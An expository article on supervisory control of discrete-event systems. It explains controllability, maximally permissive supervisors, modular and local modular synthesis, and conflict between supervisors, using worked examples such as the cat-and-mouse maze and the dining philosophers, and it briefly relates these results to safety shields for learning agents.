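# Modular and decentralized supervisory control of discrete-event systems, and what it settled for shield synthesis

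## Events, languages and supervisors

Supervisory control theory is a branch of control engineering for discrete-event systems, which change state only when an event occurs, such as a part arriving at a machine, a packet going missing, or a barrier coming down in front of a bridge. An algorithm derives a supervisor from a model of the system and a model of the requirements on it. The supervisor follows events as they occur and disables some of them, so that the requirements hold whatever the rest of the system does. If the models are right, the supervisor is correct by construction. *Overview and Performance Evaluation of Supervisory Controller Synthesis with Eclipse ESCET v4.0* (Hendriks, Reniers and colleagues, 2025) lists a movable bridge, a waterway lock, a lithography machine and the patient table of an MRI scanner among the systems for which engineers have derived supervisors this way.

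A large system has many components and requirements, and a single supervisor for all of them soon becomes too large to compute. Much of the theory therefore concerns how to divide the work among several supervisors, and when those supervisors together exert the same control as a single one would. Shields are synthesized runtime components that remove or replace a learning agent's unsafe actions, and their designers face the same question when they ask whether two shields that are each sound remain sound when both act at once.

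Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham began the theory in the early 1980s. Control theory then dealt mostly with differential equations, while people who worked on factories, traffic and databases relied on simulation, queueing models and hand-written synchronization code. In *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems*, Wonham, Cai and Rudie (2018) describe the theory's reception as between indifference and hostility. Computer scientists thought its use of finite automata was trivial, and control engineers thought it was impractical. An anonymous reviewer wrote that finite automata "have no place in control engineering." A third journal eventually accepted the main paper, which was published in 1987.

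### A machine and its language

The standard first example, which Ramadge and Wonham (1989) use in *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*, is a machine with three states: idle, working and down. The machine goes from idle to working when it takes a workpiece (event α). It then either finishes the piece (β) and returns to idle, or breaks down (λ). A repair (μ) returns it from down to idle. This model is an automaton, drawn as three circles and four labelled arrows. An automaton that represents the uncontrolled system is called the plant. The model has no clock or probabilities; events happen for reasons outside it, and only their order matters.

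A run of the machine is a string of events, such as αβαλμ. The set of all strings that a plant G can generate from its initial state is its language, L(G). For the machine,

L(G) = (αβ + αλμ)∗(ε + α + αλ),

where + means "or", the star means any number of repetitions (none included) and ε is the empty string. So a run consists of complete cycles followed, perhaps, by an unfinished one. Every beginning of a string in L(G) is also in L(G), because the machine cannot get to αλ without passing through α. For any language K, the set of all beginnings of its strings is the prefix closure, written K̄, and K is closed if K = K̄.

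The designer marks the states that stand for a completed task, here the idle state. The strings that end in a marked state form the marked language, Lₘ(G) = (αβ + αλμ)∗. The machine can continue after reaching a marked state. A plant is nonblocking if every reachable state has a path to some marked state or, equivalently, if the prefix closure of Lₘ(G) is all of L(G). The machine is nonblocking, but it would not be without the repair event, because it could not return to idle after αλ.

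### What a supervisor can enforce

Events that a supervisor can prevent are called controllable, and the rest form the set Σᵤ of uncontrollable events. For example, a supervisor might be able to hold back a new workpiece (α) or a repair (μ), but not a breakdown (λ) or the completion of a piece already in the machine (β). A supervisor is a map f that assigns to each string s generated so far the set f(s) of events enabled next, which must include every event in Σᵤ. The controlled behaviour L(G, f) starts with ε and grows one event at a time. If s belongs to it, σ is in f(s) and the plant can generate sσ, then sσ also belongs to it. Some papers, including *Marking Data-Informativity and Data-Driven Supervisory Control of Discrete-Event Systems* (Liu, Fuchiwaki and Cai, 2026), let the map list the disabled events instead, which makes no substantive difference. In an implementation, the supervisor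 is usually an automaton that runs beside the plant, with a list of enabled events attached to each state.

A supervisor can only disable events; it never makes one happen. Wonham and colleagues explain that they chose the word "supervisor" because a "controller" conventionally forces action. They add that the theory can model forcing where an application needs it.

Now take the requirement that the machine should never break down, K = (αβ)∗(ε + α). No supervisor can produce this behaviour. Once the machine has started on a piece, λ may occur, and the string αλ lies outside K. The general condition that K violates is controllability. A language K is controllable with respect to G if

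K̄Σᵤ ∩ L(G) ⊆ K̄.

If appending an uncontrollable event to a prefix of a string in K gives a string that the plant can generate, that string must also be a prefix of a string in K.

For a nonempty closed requirement K ⊆ L(G), a supervisor f with L(G, f) = K exists exactly when K is controllable. To see that controllability is necessary, suppose s is in K and the plant can follow it with an uncontrollable event σ. The supervisor cannot disable σ, so sσ occurs under supervision and must be in K. For sufficiency, let f(s) contain all uncontrollable events and those controllable σ for which sσ is in K. Then L(G, f) = K by induction on string length. Both languages contain ε. If s is in both, a controllable event can extend s under supervision only if the result is in K, and any uncontrollable event the plant can add keeps the string in K by controllability. Conversely, f enables every event that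 extends s to a string in K.

When completed tasks matter, there is one more condition. Ramadge and Wonham show that, for a nonempty K ⊆ Lₘ(G), a nonblocking supervisor whose marked behaviour is exactly K exists if and only if K is controllable and K̄ ∩ Lₘ(G) = K. The equation is needed because a supervisor can enable and disable events but cannot change which plant states count as complete. For example, a designer might want only an even number of machine cycles to count as a finished task. Every string of the plant is a prefix of some such task, so K is controllable and there is nothing to disable. But the machine is idle after one cycle, and idle is a marked state, so a single cycle is a finished task in the plant but not in K.

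A common way to avoid this is to let the supervisor mark strings, so that a controlled string counts as complete only if it belongs to K. *Relative Observability of Discrete-Event Systems and its Supremal Sublanguages* (2013) notes that this convention makes the added equation unnecessary, and *Quantitatively Nonblocking Supervisory Control of Discrete-Event Systems* (2021) uses it to state the existence theorem with controllability as the only condition.

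### The largest controllable language

Most requirements an engineer writes down are not controllable, so the designer usually has to enforce a stricter one. Because controllable languages are closed under union, there is always a single least restrictive option, and the designer does not have to choose among incomparable compromises.

Any union of controllable languages is controllable. Suppose K₁ and K₂ are controllable. Every prefix of a string in K₁ ∪ K₂ is a prefix of a string in one of the two, say K₁. If the plant can extend that prefix with an uncontrollable event, the result is still a prefix of a string in K₁, and therefore of one in the union. The same argument works for infinitely many languages. The union of all controllable languages contained in a requirement K is therefore the largest controllable language contained in K, called the supremal controllable sublanguage, K↑. A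 supervisor that implements K↑ is maximally permissive, meaning that it allows everything any correct supervisor would allow.

If K satisfies the marking equation K = K̄ ∩ Lₘ(G), so does K↑. Any string in Lₘ(G) that is a prefix of a string in K↑ is also in K, by the equation for K. Adding it to K↑ doesn't change the prefix closure, so the enlarged language is still controllable. Since K↑ is the largest controllable sublanguage of K, it must already contain the string.

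The best supervisor can still be useless. If the requirement is that the machine never break down, K↑ contains only the empty string, and its supervisor never lets the machine start. Ramadge and Wonham point out that an optimal supervisor may not exist in extensions of the model with communication delay or simultaneous events. It also may not exist when the supervisor observes only some of the events.

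The algorithm that computes K↑ for finite automata first forms the synchronous product of the plant and the requirement, which runs the two side by side. Its states are pairs, one state from each automaton. An event in both alphabets occurs only when both automata can take it, and it moves both; an event in only one alphabet moves only that automaton. A pair is marked if both its members are. With m plant states and n requirement states, there are at most mn pairs. The algorithm then deletes every pair in which the plant can take an uncontrollable event that the requirement forbids, and every pair from which no path leads to a marked pair. These deletions may leave another pair with an uncontrollable event leading to a deleted pair, or with no path to a marked one, so the algorithm repeats the checks until a pass deletes nothing.

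In terms of languages the same computation starts from K₀ = K and sets Kⱼ₊₁ = Ω(Kⱼ), where

Ω(J) = K ∩ sup{T : T = T̄, TΣᵤ ∩ L(G) ⊆ J̄}.

Ω(J) contains the strings of K along which no single uncontrollable event leads out of J̄. K↑ is the largest language that Ω leaves unchanged. Ramadge and Wonham give a bound of mn iterations and a total running time of order m²n². The bound on iterations makes sense in terms of pairs, since each iteration except the last removes at least one pair.

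Liu and colleagues give an example small enough to work through by hand. A robot has three permitted routes to its goal, the strings acb, adf and bcf. Event d is an uncontrollable drift that can carry the robot into a danger zone after ac, so the first pass drops acb. The two remaining routes form a controllable language, and the iteration stops. Once the robot has made move a, the resulting supervisor disables e, which lies on none of the permitted routes, and c, which is harmless in itself but would let the drift carry the robot into the danger zone.

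### The cat and the mouse

The best-known example of a single supervisor is Ramadge and Wonham's maze, which has five rooms, numbered 0 to 4, and contains a cat and a mouse. Each animal has its own one-way doors. The cat's doors form two circuits, 0→1→2→0 and 0→3→4→0, and the mouse's form the same circuits in reverse, 0→2→1→0 and 0→4→3→0. The cat also has a two-way door between rooms 1 and 3 that cannot be locked. The supervisor can open and close all the other doors. The cat starts in room 2 and the mouse in room 4. The supervisor must keep them from ever being in the same room and ensure that they can always return to the starting position, while giving both as much freedom as those limits allow.

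The plant has 25 states, one for each pair of rooms. Synthesis first deletes the five in which the animals share a room. It also deletes the state with the cat in room 1 and the mouse in room 3, because the cat can walk through the door that cannot be locked, and the state with their positions swapped. The state with the cat in room 0 and the mouse in room 3 is safe, but the supervisor would have to keep every door shut forever. The cat's two doors lead to room 3, where the mouse is, and to room 1, which gives a state already deleted. The mouse's only door leads to room 0, where the cat is. The requirement about returning home therefore rules this state out, although a safety requirement alone would allow it.

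Six positions remain reachable from the start. When both animals are at home, either may leave. If the cat goes out, the mouse stays shut in room 4 and the cat may go anywhere else. If the mouse goes out, the cat stays shut in room 2 and the mouse goes through rooms 3 and 0 and back to 4. Ramadge and Wonham reduce the supervisor further to an automaton with two states, which is enough because the doors only need to respond to whether both animals are at home. Deciding whether a given supervisor has an equivalent automaton with at most k states is NP-complete, so researchers don't expect to find a fast method that works in every case.

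### Why one supervisor is not enough

The maze's two components share no events. In most systems, some events are shared by several components, as when one machine hands a part to the next, and the synchronous product covers these too. It also separates two reasons why an event may be unavailable. In their tool, Hendriks and colleagues explain, an event is physically impossible at a given moment if a plant automaton cannot take it, but if only a requirement automaton blocks it, the event is possible and the supervisor has to disable it.

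Natural projection goes back from the whole to a part by erasing from a string all events outside a chosen set. With two copies of the machine, the joint string α₁α₂β₁λ₂ projects to α₁β₁ for the first machine and to α₂λ₂ for the second. A string belongs to the language of a product exactly when each of its projections belongs to the language of the corresponding component. Projection loses information, so someone who sees only the first machine cannot tell α₁ from α₁α₂.

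A product of p components with n states each can have nᵖ states. Three copies of the three-state machine have 27 states and 108 transitions, and Wonham and colleagues mention a workcell of ten machines with five states each, which comes to about ten million states. The algorithm for K↑ runs in time polynomial in m, the number of plant states, but m grows exponentially with the number of components.

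In *libFAUDES*, Moor, Schmidt and Perk (2008) used the software library of that name to measure how the number of states grows as a system gains components. For one cat and one mouse in the five-room maze, the supervisor had 6 states. With two, three and four of each, it had 24, 90 and 336. For the dining philosophers, a textbook problem in which neighbours at a round table compete for forks, the number of states rose from 3 with two philosophers to 94,578 with thirteen. With fourteen, the computation exceeded the gigabyte of memory they allowed. The growth depends partly on how one builds the model. When Moor and colleagues counted the animals in each room instead of tracking each one, the supervisor for four cats and four mice shrank from 336 states to 49, but the memory needed to compute it fell only from 284 megabytes to 254.

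Raw state counts also make problems look harder than they are for modern tools. Hendriks and colleagues store sets of states as binary decision diagrams, compact graphs of yes-or-no questions, so the program never lists the states one by one. Their bridge model has about 5.9 × 10³³ uncontrolled states, and a laptop computes its supervisor in 0.3 seconds. The waterway lock, with 6 × 10³² states, takes 0.7 seconds. But a wafer scanner (a machine that prints circuits on silicon) with only 530,000 states takes 97 seconds at the default settings. Computation time seems to depend more on how regular the set of good states is than on how many there are.

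The method also reaches its limit on the wafer scanner. That model has only one production wafer in the machine, and tuned settings cut its computation time to about four seconds. Two wafers take some ten minutes, and three take more than eight hours. With four, the computation either ran out of memory or was still running after 100 hours. The complete model needs seven wafers.

Some problems have enough structure to be solved without building the product. Ramadge and Wonham consider p components with no events in common, of which at most k may be in certain designated states at once, as with users of a shared resource. Because each component can be analysed separately, one can decide in time polynomial in n and p whether a supervisor can enforce this limit without restricting what any component does on its own. Ramadge and Wonham report that if the components share even one event, the general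 problem has no polynomial-time algorithm, though one exists under reasonable restrictions on the shared events.

The more general remedy is to replace the single supervisor with several small ones, one for each requirement or component. They run together, and a controllable event occurs only if every supervisor in charge of it enables it, so nobody has to write down the product of them all. Checking the parts separately can miss a deadlock, however. In the maze, the position with the cat in 0 and the mouse in 3 breaks no safety rule, and only a check on the two animals together shows that neither can move.

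## Combining supervisors built for separate requirements

Two supervisors f and g that run together on one plant form what Ramadge and Wonham call their conjunction, which enables only the events that both enable:

(f ∧ g)(s) = f(s) ∩ g(s).

Both f(s) and g(s) contain every uncontrollable event, so their intersection does too, and f ∧ g is itself a supervisor. To implement it, an engineer runs the two supervisor automata in parallel and enables only the events that both currently enable. The order of combination doesn't matter, so an engineer can add a requirement without rewriting the existing supervisors.

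The behaviour under f ∧ g is the overlap of the behaviours that f and g would each allow alone:

L(G, f ∧ g) = L(G, f) ∩ L(G, g).

The proof is by induction on the length of strings. Both sides contain ε. If s belongs to both sides and the plant can follow it with σ, then sσ belongs to each side exactly when σ is in both f(s) and g(s). So if f keeps the plant within one requirement and g keeps it within another, f ∧ g keeps it within both. A similar equality holds for completed tasks. If Lₘ(G, f) is the set of strings in Lₘ(G) that can still occur under f, then Lₘ(G, f ∧ g) = Lₘ(G, f) ∩ Lₘ(G, g).

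Safety therefore survives conjunction in every case, but the ability to complete tasks may not.

### Conflict

In a variant of the earlier three-state machine, with events α (start), β (finish) and λ (breakdown), repairs can be done by the factory's own staff (μ) or by the manufacturer (ν). A supervisor can disable either kind of repair. One requirement, K₁ = (αβ + αλμ)∗, allows only repairs by the staff, to save money. Another, K₂ = (αβ + αλν)∗, allows only repairs by the manufacturer, to protect the warranty. Each language is controllable and has a nonblocking supervisor that only has to disable one kind of repair. If both supervisors run at once, the first breakdown is permanent, because one disables μ and the other disables ν.

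The string αλ is a prefix of a string in K₁ and of a string in K₂, but no string that belongs to both languages begins with it. Two languages are nonconflicting if this never happens: whenever they share a prefix, they also share a complete string that begins with it. With C = K₁ ∩ K₂, the condition is

C̄ = K̄₁ ∩ K̄₂.

Any prefix of a string in C is also a prefix of a string in K₁ and of a string in K₂, so the left side is always contained in the right, and only the reverse inclusion can fail.

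Conflict can also destroy controllability. In the example, the intersection C = (αβ)∗ describes a machine that never breaks down, which no supervisor can guarantee. But if K₁ and K₂ are controllable and nonconflicting, their intersection is controllable. To see this, suppose s is in C̄ and the plant can follow it with an uncontrollable event σ. Since s is in K̄₁ and K₁ is controllable, sσ is in K̄₁, and by the same argument it is in K̄₂. Because the languages are nonconflicting, sσ is then in C̄. This last step fails for the two repair requirements, since α is in C̄ and λ can follow it, but αλ is in K̄₁ ∩ K̄₂ and not in C̄.

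If the marking equation K = K̄ ∩ Lₘ(G) holds for K₁ and K₂, it also holds for C without any such assumption. Any string of Lₘ(G) that lies in C̄ also lies in K̄₁ and K̄₂, so it lies in K₁ and K₂, and therefore in C.

Most requirements are not controllable as written, so the engineer computes K₁↑ and K₂↑ and combines the supervisors for those. A single supervisor for both requirements would implement (K₁ ∩ K₂)↑. If K₁↑ and K₂↑ are nonconflicting, the two approaches give the same result:

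K₁↑ ∩ K₂↑ = (K₁ ∩ K₂)↑.

The largest controllable sublanguage of K₁ ∩ K₂ lies within K₁, so it also lies within K₁↑, the largest controllable sublanguage of K₁. It lies within K₂↑ for the same reason. Conversely, K₁↑ ∩ K₂↑ lies within K₁ ∩ K₂, and it is controllable if K₁↑ and K₂↑ do not conflict. In that case, it lies within the largest controllable sublanguage of K₁ ∩ K₂.

Only the converse used the assumption about conflict, so even without it, separately computed supervisors never disable an event that a single supervisor for both requirements would enable. They can only err by allowing too much. In the repair example, K₁↑ ∩ K₂↑ is (αβ)∗, while (K₁ ∩ K₂)↑ contains only the empty string. A single supervisor would never let the machine start, because any start might lead to a breakdown that nobody is allowed to repair.

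The equality always holds for closed requirements. Two closed languages cannot conflict, because any prefix they share is already a string in both. If K is closed, K↑ is closed too, because adding any missing prefixes would give a larger controllable language within K, and K↑ is already the largest.

Any requirement that only lists things that must never happen is closed. An engineer with fifty such requirements can compute a supervisor for each, run them together, and get exactly the behaviour that a single supervisor for all fifty would allow. This guarantee covers only safety. Treated as closed languages, K̄₁ and K̄₂ from the repair example are compatible, and the conjunction of their supervisors is the best possible one. It violates neither requirement, but it lets the machine run until it breaks down and then leaves it down forever.

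Whether tasks can still be completed also depends on conflict. If f and g are nonblocking supervisors, f ∧ g is nonblocking exactly when Lₘ(G, f) and Lₘ(G, g) are nonconflicting. Because f is nonblocking, L(G, f) is the prefix closure of Lₘ(G, f), and the same is true of g. A string can therefore occur under f ∧ g exactly when it is a prefix of some string in each marked language, and it completes a task exactly when it belongs to both languages. f ∧ g is nonblocking exactly when every string that can occur extends to one that completes a task, which is also the condition for the marked languages to be nonconflicting.

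*Model Properties for Efficient Synthesis of Nonblocking Modular Supervisors* (Goorden, van de Mortel-Fronczak and colleagues, 2020) describes the whole procedure. For n requirements, one solves n synthesis problems, each with the full plant and a single requirement. If the resulting supervisors are nonconflicting, together they are safe, controllable, nonblocking and maximally permissive for the original problem. If they conflict, one can synthesize a coordinator to restore these properties.

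### A factory with three machines

Ramadge and Wonham work through a small factory in which splitting the supervisor succeeds. Machines M₁ and M₂ feed parts into a buffer with three slots, and M₃ takes its workpieces from the buffer. All three are copies of the three-state machine, so the plant is their 27-state product. There are four requirements:

- The buffer must not overflow.
- M₃ must not try to take a part from an empty buffer.
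- Staff must repair M₁ and M₂ in the order in which they broke down.
- Staff must repair M₃ before either of the others.

The automaton that combines the requirements has 32 states and 248 transitions. The single supervisor that Ramadge and Wonham compute from it has 96 states and 302 transitions.

The 96 states can be counted by hand. Because β₁ and β₂ are uncontrollable, a working feeder may deliver its part to the buffer at any moment, so the supervisor must keep one slot free for each working feeder. If both feeders are working, the buffer can hold at most one part, which gives 2 combinations. If exactly one is working, the other is idle or down and the buffer can hold at most two parts, which gives 12. If neither is working and at least one is idle, the buffer can hold zero to three parts, which also gives 12. If both are down, the supervisor must record which failed first, and the buffer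 can hold at most two parts because a slot was still reserved for the second feeder when it failed. This gives 6. M₃ can be in any of its three states in each of these 32 combinations, which gives 96 states.

The modular solution uses four small automata. The one that prevents overflow tracks the number of empty slots minus the number of working feeders. This difference falls by one when a feeder starts and rises by one when M₃ takes a part or a feeder breaks down, since a breakdown destroys the workpiece. It doesn't change when a feeder finishes a part, because the part fills the slot reserved for it. When it reaches zero, the supervisor disables α₁ and α₂.

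Preventing underflow is easier because α₃ is controllable. A second automaton counts the full slots and disables α₃ when none are full. A third records the order in which M₁ and M₂ broke down and disables out-of-turn repairs. A fourth disables the repair of M₁ and M₂ while M₃ is down. With three slots, the four automata have 4, 4, 4 and 2 states.

These supervisors do not conflict, so their conjunction is nonblocking. From any reachable state, the staff can repair M₃ and then the feeders in order, the working machines can finish, and M₃ can empty the buffer, and no supervisor disables any of these steps. Ramadge and Wonham confirm that the conjunction exerts the same control as the 96-state supervisor.

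The small automata are also easier to read and change than the single large supervisor. Each one corresponds to one requirement, while the large supervisor doesn't show the requirements separately. If the factory switches to a ten-slot buffer, two of the small automata grow from 4 states to 11 each and the others stay the same. The single supervisor grows to 306 states and has to be recomputed.

Ramadge and Wonham also compare the time needed to check controllability. If the plant has m states and a requirement has n, the check takes time of order nm. Intersecting k such requirements can produce an automaton with nᵏ states, so checking the intersection takes time of order nᵏm, while checking the requirements separately takes time of order knm. These are upper bounds, which Ramadge and Wonham call conservative. In the factory, synthesis for the combined requirement starts from at most 27 ×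 32 = 864 pairs of states. Separate syntheses for the three automata that make up that requirement (one covers both buffer rules) start from at most 108, 108 and 54 pairs.

The comparison leaves out the check for conflict, which can itself require a lot of computation. In *PSPACE-completeness of Modular Supervisory Control Problems*, Rohloff and Lafortune (2005) showed that many problems about supervising modular systems are PSPACE-complete, and nobody knows an efficient general method for solving such problems.

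### Two users and two resources

The two repair requirements obviously conflicted. Requirements that look compatible can also conflict, even in a plant where the supervisor can prevent every harmful move.

Suppose two users share resources A and B, and each needs both to do a job. User 1 takes A (event a₁), then B (b₁), then releases both (r₁). User 2 takes B (b₂), then A (a₂), then releases both (r₂). A supervisor can disable any event in which a user takes a resource. Each user has three states, so the plant has nine, and only the state where both users are idle is marked.

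One requirement is that the users never hold A at the same time, and the other is the same for B. Goorden and colleagues write such requirements as an event that "needs" a condition. For A, the event a₁ needs user 2 not to hold A, and a₂ needs user 1 not to hold A. The rules for B have the same form.

The supervisor for A rules out two of the nine states, those in which user 2 has both resources while user 1 has A or both. From each of the other seven, both users can finish. Suppose user 1 has taken A and user 2 has taken B. The requirement for A doesn't prevent user 1 from taking B as well, so user 1 can finish and release both, and user 2 can then take A. The supervisor for B also leaves seven states and is nonblocking. From the same state, user 2 can take A, finish and release both, and user 1 can then take B.

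Together, the two supervisors leave six states:

| | User 2 idle | User 2 holds B | User 2 holds B and A |
|---|---|---|---|
| **User 1 idle** | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| **User 1 holds A** | allowed | allowed, but a deadlock | both would hold A |
| **User 1 holds A and B** | allowed | both would hold B | both would hold A and B |

The string a₁b₂ leads to the middle cell. The supervisor for B disables b₁ there, because user 2 has B. The supervisor for A disables a₂, because user 1 has A. Neither user can release its resource until it has finished, so no further event can occur.

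The two supervisors conflict because a₁b₂ is a prefix of a completed task under each of them, but no completed task that both allow begins with a₁b₂. The supervisor for A allows it to continue as a₁b₂b₁r₁a₂r₂, and the supervisor for B allows a₁b₂a₂r₂b₁r₁. Each continuation needs an event that the other supervisor disables.

A single supervisor for both requirements would delete the deadlocked state and keep the other five. It would disable b₂ whenever user 1 holds A, even if B is free, and a₁ whenever user 2 holds B, even if A is free. Neither separate supervisor would do this, because each enforces a rule only about who holds one resource. Each is already correct and maximally permissive for its own requirement, so removing the deadlock takes an additional component or a redesign.

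The conflict depends on the plant as much as on the requirements. If user 2 also took A first and then B, the rule about A would allow only one user to hold anything at a time. That would leave five states, and the rule about B would never have to disable anything. So one cannot tell whether two requirements conflict without a model of the system they apply to.

A blocked system can still generate events. Suppose each user can also query whether a resource is free, as a program does when it repeatedly tries a lock. After a₁b₂, these queries can continue forever, but no marked state can be reached, which is called a livelock. A test that only checks for states with no enabled events would miss it, while the nonblocking condition rules out both deadlock and livelock.

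Wonham and colleagues call separately built supervisors "myopic" and list livelock and deadlock among the possible results of running them together. They write that in benign cases the supervisors cooperate and reproduce the behaviour of a single supervisor.

### Using only the relevant components

Separate synthesis reduces nᵏm to knm, so the number of requirements is no longer in the exponent. But it still uses the whole plant for every requirement, and m still grows exponentially with the number of components.

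Manufacturing systems consist of many subsystems running at the same time, and most requirements concern only a few of them. In *Controle Supervisório Modular de Sistemas de Manufatura*, Max de Queiroz and José Cury therefore build the supervisor for each requirement on a local plant that contains only the components the requirement affects. They call this method local modular control. Hill, Tilbury and Lafortune (2008), in *Modular Supervisory Control with Equivalence-Based Conflict Resolution*, give an explicit rule for choosing these components. An event is relevant to an automaton if, in at least one of the automaton's states, it cannot occur or leads to a different state. The local plant for a requirement Eⱼ is the synchronous product of all components that share a relevant event with Eⱼ.

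For a local plant Gⱼ, the local requirement is Kⱼ = Lₘ(Gⱼ ‖ Eⱼ), where ‖ is the synchronous product. The local supervisor implements the largest sublanguage of Kⱼ that is controllable with respect to Gⱼ. On the full system, it neither tracks nor restricts events outside Gⱼ.

The reduction in synthesis size depends on how the requirements overlap. It is small in the three-machine factory, because only the rule about the order of repairs involves fewer than three machines. That rule involves M₁ and M₂, so its local plant has 9 states instead of 27. The reduction is far larger for a production line of ten three-state machines with a three-slot buffer between each pair of neighbours. The full plant has 59,049 states. A single synthesis for all nine buffers could start from about 15 billion pairs of plant and requirement states, and a separate synthesis on the full plant could start from 236,196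 pairs for each buffer. With local modular control, the synthesis for each buffer includes only the machines on either side of it and starts from at most 36 pairs.

De Queiroz and Cury's method assumes that the plant's components share no events, which is true of the machines in the line. Ramadge and Wonham called such a collection a product system. Under this assumption, the local supervisor for a requirement is as permissive as any supervisor that could be built for it on the full plant, provided that the omitted components can always complete their own tasks.

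To see why, let M be the language that the best supervisor on the full plant allows, and erase from its strings every event outside Gⱼ. The projected language satisfies the local requirement and is controllable with respect to Gⱼ. If Gⱼ can generate an uncontrollable event after some projected string, the full plant can generate it after the corresponding full string, because no other component takes part in the event. M must therefore allow the event, and so must its projection. The projection lies within the local supervisor's language, because that is the largest controllable language satisfying the requirement. Conversely, on the full plant, the local supervisor obeys the requirement, never disables an uncontrollable event, and leaves every component able to finish, so it cannot be more permissive than the best supervisor there.

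Local supervisors have different alphabets, so combining them requires a more general form of the result on intersections. *Computation of Controllable and Coobservable Sublanguages in Decentralized Supervisory Control via Communication* (2015) includes this form as a lemma. Let K₁ be controllable with respect to a closed plant language L₁, and K₂ with respect to L₂. If K₁ and K₂ are nonconflicting when run in parallel, then K₁ ‖ K₂ is controllable with respect to L₁ ‖ L₂. The proof adds projections to the earlier argument. An uncontrollable event leaves a supervisor's projected string unchanged if the event is not in that supervisor's alphabet; otherwise, controllability keeps the projected string within K̄₁ or K̄₂.

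The argument for maximal permissiveness assumes that no other component takes part in the event, so it fails when components share events. For example, a conveyor might be able to send a part at any moment by an uncontrollable event, while the receiving machine physically cannot accept one when its door is shut. A local plant that includes only the conveyor allows deliveries that cannot happen in the real system. A supervisor built on it will be safe, but it may stop the conveyor unnecessarily.

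For closed languages, *A Uniform Approach to Maximal Permissiveness in Modular Control of Discrete-Event Systems* (2019) gives a condition, global mutual controllability, under which one can compute the supremal controllable sublanguage module by module. Each component's language is extended to the full alphabet, so that events outside the component's own alphabet may occur at any time, and each extended language must be controllable with respect to the other. Roughly, neither component may block an uncontrollable event that the other permits. The condition is sufficient but stricter than necessary. Two copies of the three-state machine with no events in common fail it, even though their local supervisors lose no permissiveness. They fail because the extended language of the second machine permits the first to break down while idle, which the first machine cannot do.

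Goorden and colleagues report that engineers of safety-critical infrastructure usually work from an analysis of how each part can fail. This leads them to model the plant as components that share no events, and to write requirements that make an actuator's action depend on the states of sensors and other actuators. A timed model loses the advantage of disjoint components if every component shares the event that represents the clock. *Local Modular Supervisory Control of Timed Discrete-Event Systems* (Schafaschek, de Queiroz and Cury, 2017) extends the local method to timed systems and gives necessary and sufficient conditions for the local supervisors to be jointly nonblocking and optimal.

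A single set of marked states can also hide blocking when a system has several kinds of task. If a manufacturing cell makes two products and the states that complete either one are marked, the cell counts as nonblocking as long as it can go on making the first, even if it can no longer make the second. *Modular Multitasking Supervisory Control of Composite Discrete-Event Systems* gives each class of task its own colour of marking and requires the system to remain nonblocking for every colour. It combines this with local supervisors, so synthesis does not have to compose all the subsystems.

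Local synthesis makes each supervisor easy to compute, but the supervisors can still conflict. *Secure Recovery Procedure for Manufacturing Systems using Synchronizing Automata* (2020) notes that each local supervisor is nonblocking by construction, but that together they match a single global supervisor only if their combined behaviour is also nonblocking. Two supervisors cannot conflict with each other if their local plants share no component, since neither can affect the other's events. Where local plants overlap, conflict can spread through a chain of components.

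Supervisors must be tested for conflict as a whole set, not just in pairs. Hill and colleagues define nonconflict this way, requiring the synchronous product of all the automata to be nonblocking. The need for this shows in an example with thirteen dining philosophers, each of whom takes the left fork, then the right, eats, and puts both down. The rule that only one person may hold a given fork concerns two neighbours, so its local plant has nine states. As with resource A, the supervisor keeps seven of them and is nonblocking. Any twelve of the thirteen fork supervisors work together without conflict. The fork without a supervisor is always available to the philosopher who needs it second, who can therefore eat and put both forks down. This frees a fork for one neighbour, then for the next, and so on round the table. With all thirteen supervisors running, every philosopher can pick up the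 left fork, and then nobody can eat.

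## Checking for conflict without building the whole system

The direct way to test supervisors for conflict is to build the synchronous product of the plant and all the supervisors, then check whether it is nonblocking. But engineers split the supervisor to avoid building that product. They can instead shrink the components before combining them, or design the system so that conflict cannot arise.

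### How hard the check is

Checking whether a single deterministic automaton is nonblocking takes time proportional to its size. A forward search finds every state reachable from the initial state, and a backward search finds every state with a path to a marked one. The automaton is nonblocking if the backward search finds every state that the forward search found. Masopust shows in *Complexity of Verifying Nonblockingness in Modular Supervisory Control* that this problem is NL-complete. NL is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve if it may guess its next step and stores only a few pointers into its input. All problems in NL can be solved in polynomial time.

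The problem stays NL-complete for any fixed number of automata, because one pointer per automaton is enough to store a joint state. But the product grows exponentially with the number of automata, so the polynomial time bound has a much higher degree for ten automata than for two. If the number of automata is unrestricted, the problem is PSPACE-complete, in line with Rohloff and Lafortune's earlier result.

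Masopust's proof starts from another PSPACE-complete problem, deciding whether some string takes all of a given set of deterministic automata B₁, …, Bₙ with the same alphabet to marked states. To turn this into a question about conflict, Masopust adds a new event x that leads from every marked state of each automaton to a new state. In B₁ only, a second x leads from the new state to one more. Masopust then marks every state except the one B₁ enters after the first x. Each modified automaton is nonblocking on its own. When they run together, x can occur only after a string that all the original automata accept. This x takes B₁ to its only unmarked state, which B₁ can leave only by a second x, and no other automaton can take a second x. The modified automata therefore conflict exactly when the original ones accept a common string.

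Such a string can be very long even if the automata are small. For example, four automata might count events in cycles of 2, 3, 5 and 7 states, each marking only the last state of its cycle. They have 17 states in total, but the shortest string that all four accept has 209 events. Adding a fifth such automaton with 11 states raises the length to 2,309.

Checking for conflict is still hard when the automata have only one event in common, as in timed models where the components share only the tick of a clock. Masopust classifies this case as NP-complete, which places it among the hardest problems in NP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions can be checked in polynomial time. The hardness proof encodes a logical formula in numbers of ticks. The remainder when the number is divided by the i-th prime gives the value of the i-th variable, 0 or 1. Some automata are unmarked after any number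 of ticks that leaves another remainder, and others are unmarked after any number that makes a clause of the formula false. All the automata can therefore be in marked states together only if some assignment satisfies the formula. Because the pattern of remainders repeats forever, the system is nonblocking exactly when such an assignment exists.

The argument for the other half of the classification, that the problem is no harder than NP, is weaker. It replaces each automaton by its natural projection onto the shared event, which can make a blocking system look nonblocking. Suppose one component can start with a local event b, after which it needs two ticks to finish, or with a local event c, after which it needs one. Another component allows exactly one tick and is then finished. If b occurs, the system blocks. But the projection of the first component shows only that it may be finished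 after one tick, so the product of the two projections is nonblocking. The safe conclusion is that a single shared event already makes the problem NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP.

Synthesis is also hard. *A survey on compositional algorithms for verification and synthesis in supervisory control* (Malik, Mohajerani and Fabian, 2023) cites a 2000 result by Gohari and Wonham that standard synthesis problems are NP-hard in the number of components. An algorithm that is fast on every system is therefore unlikely to exist, but one that is fast on the systems engineers build may still be possible. According to the survey, programs that list every state have handled products of about 100 million states on ordinary computers, and programs that use binary decision diagrams have gone beyond 10²⁰ states. Handling larger products requires reducing the model first.

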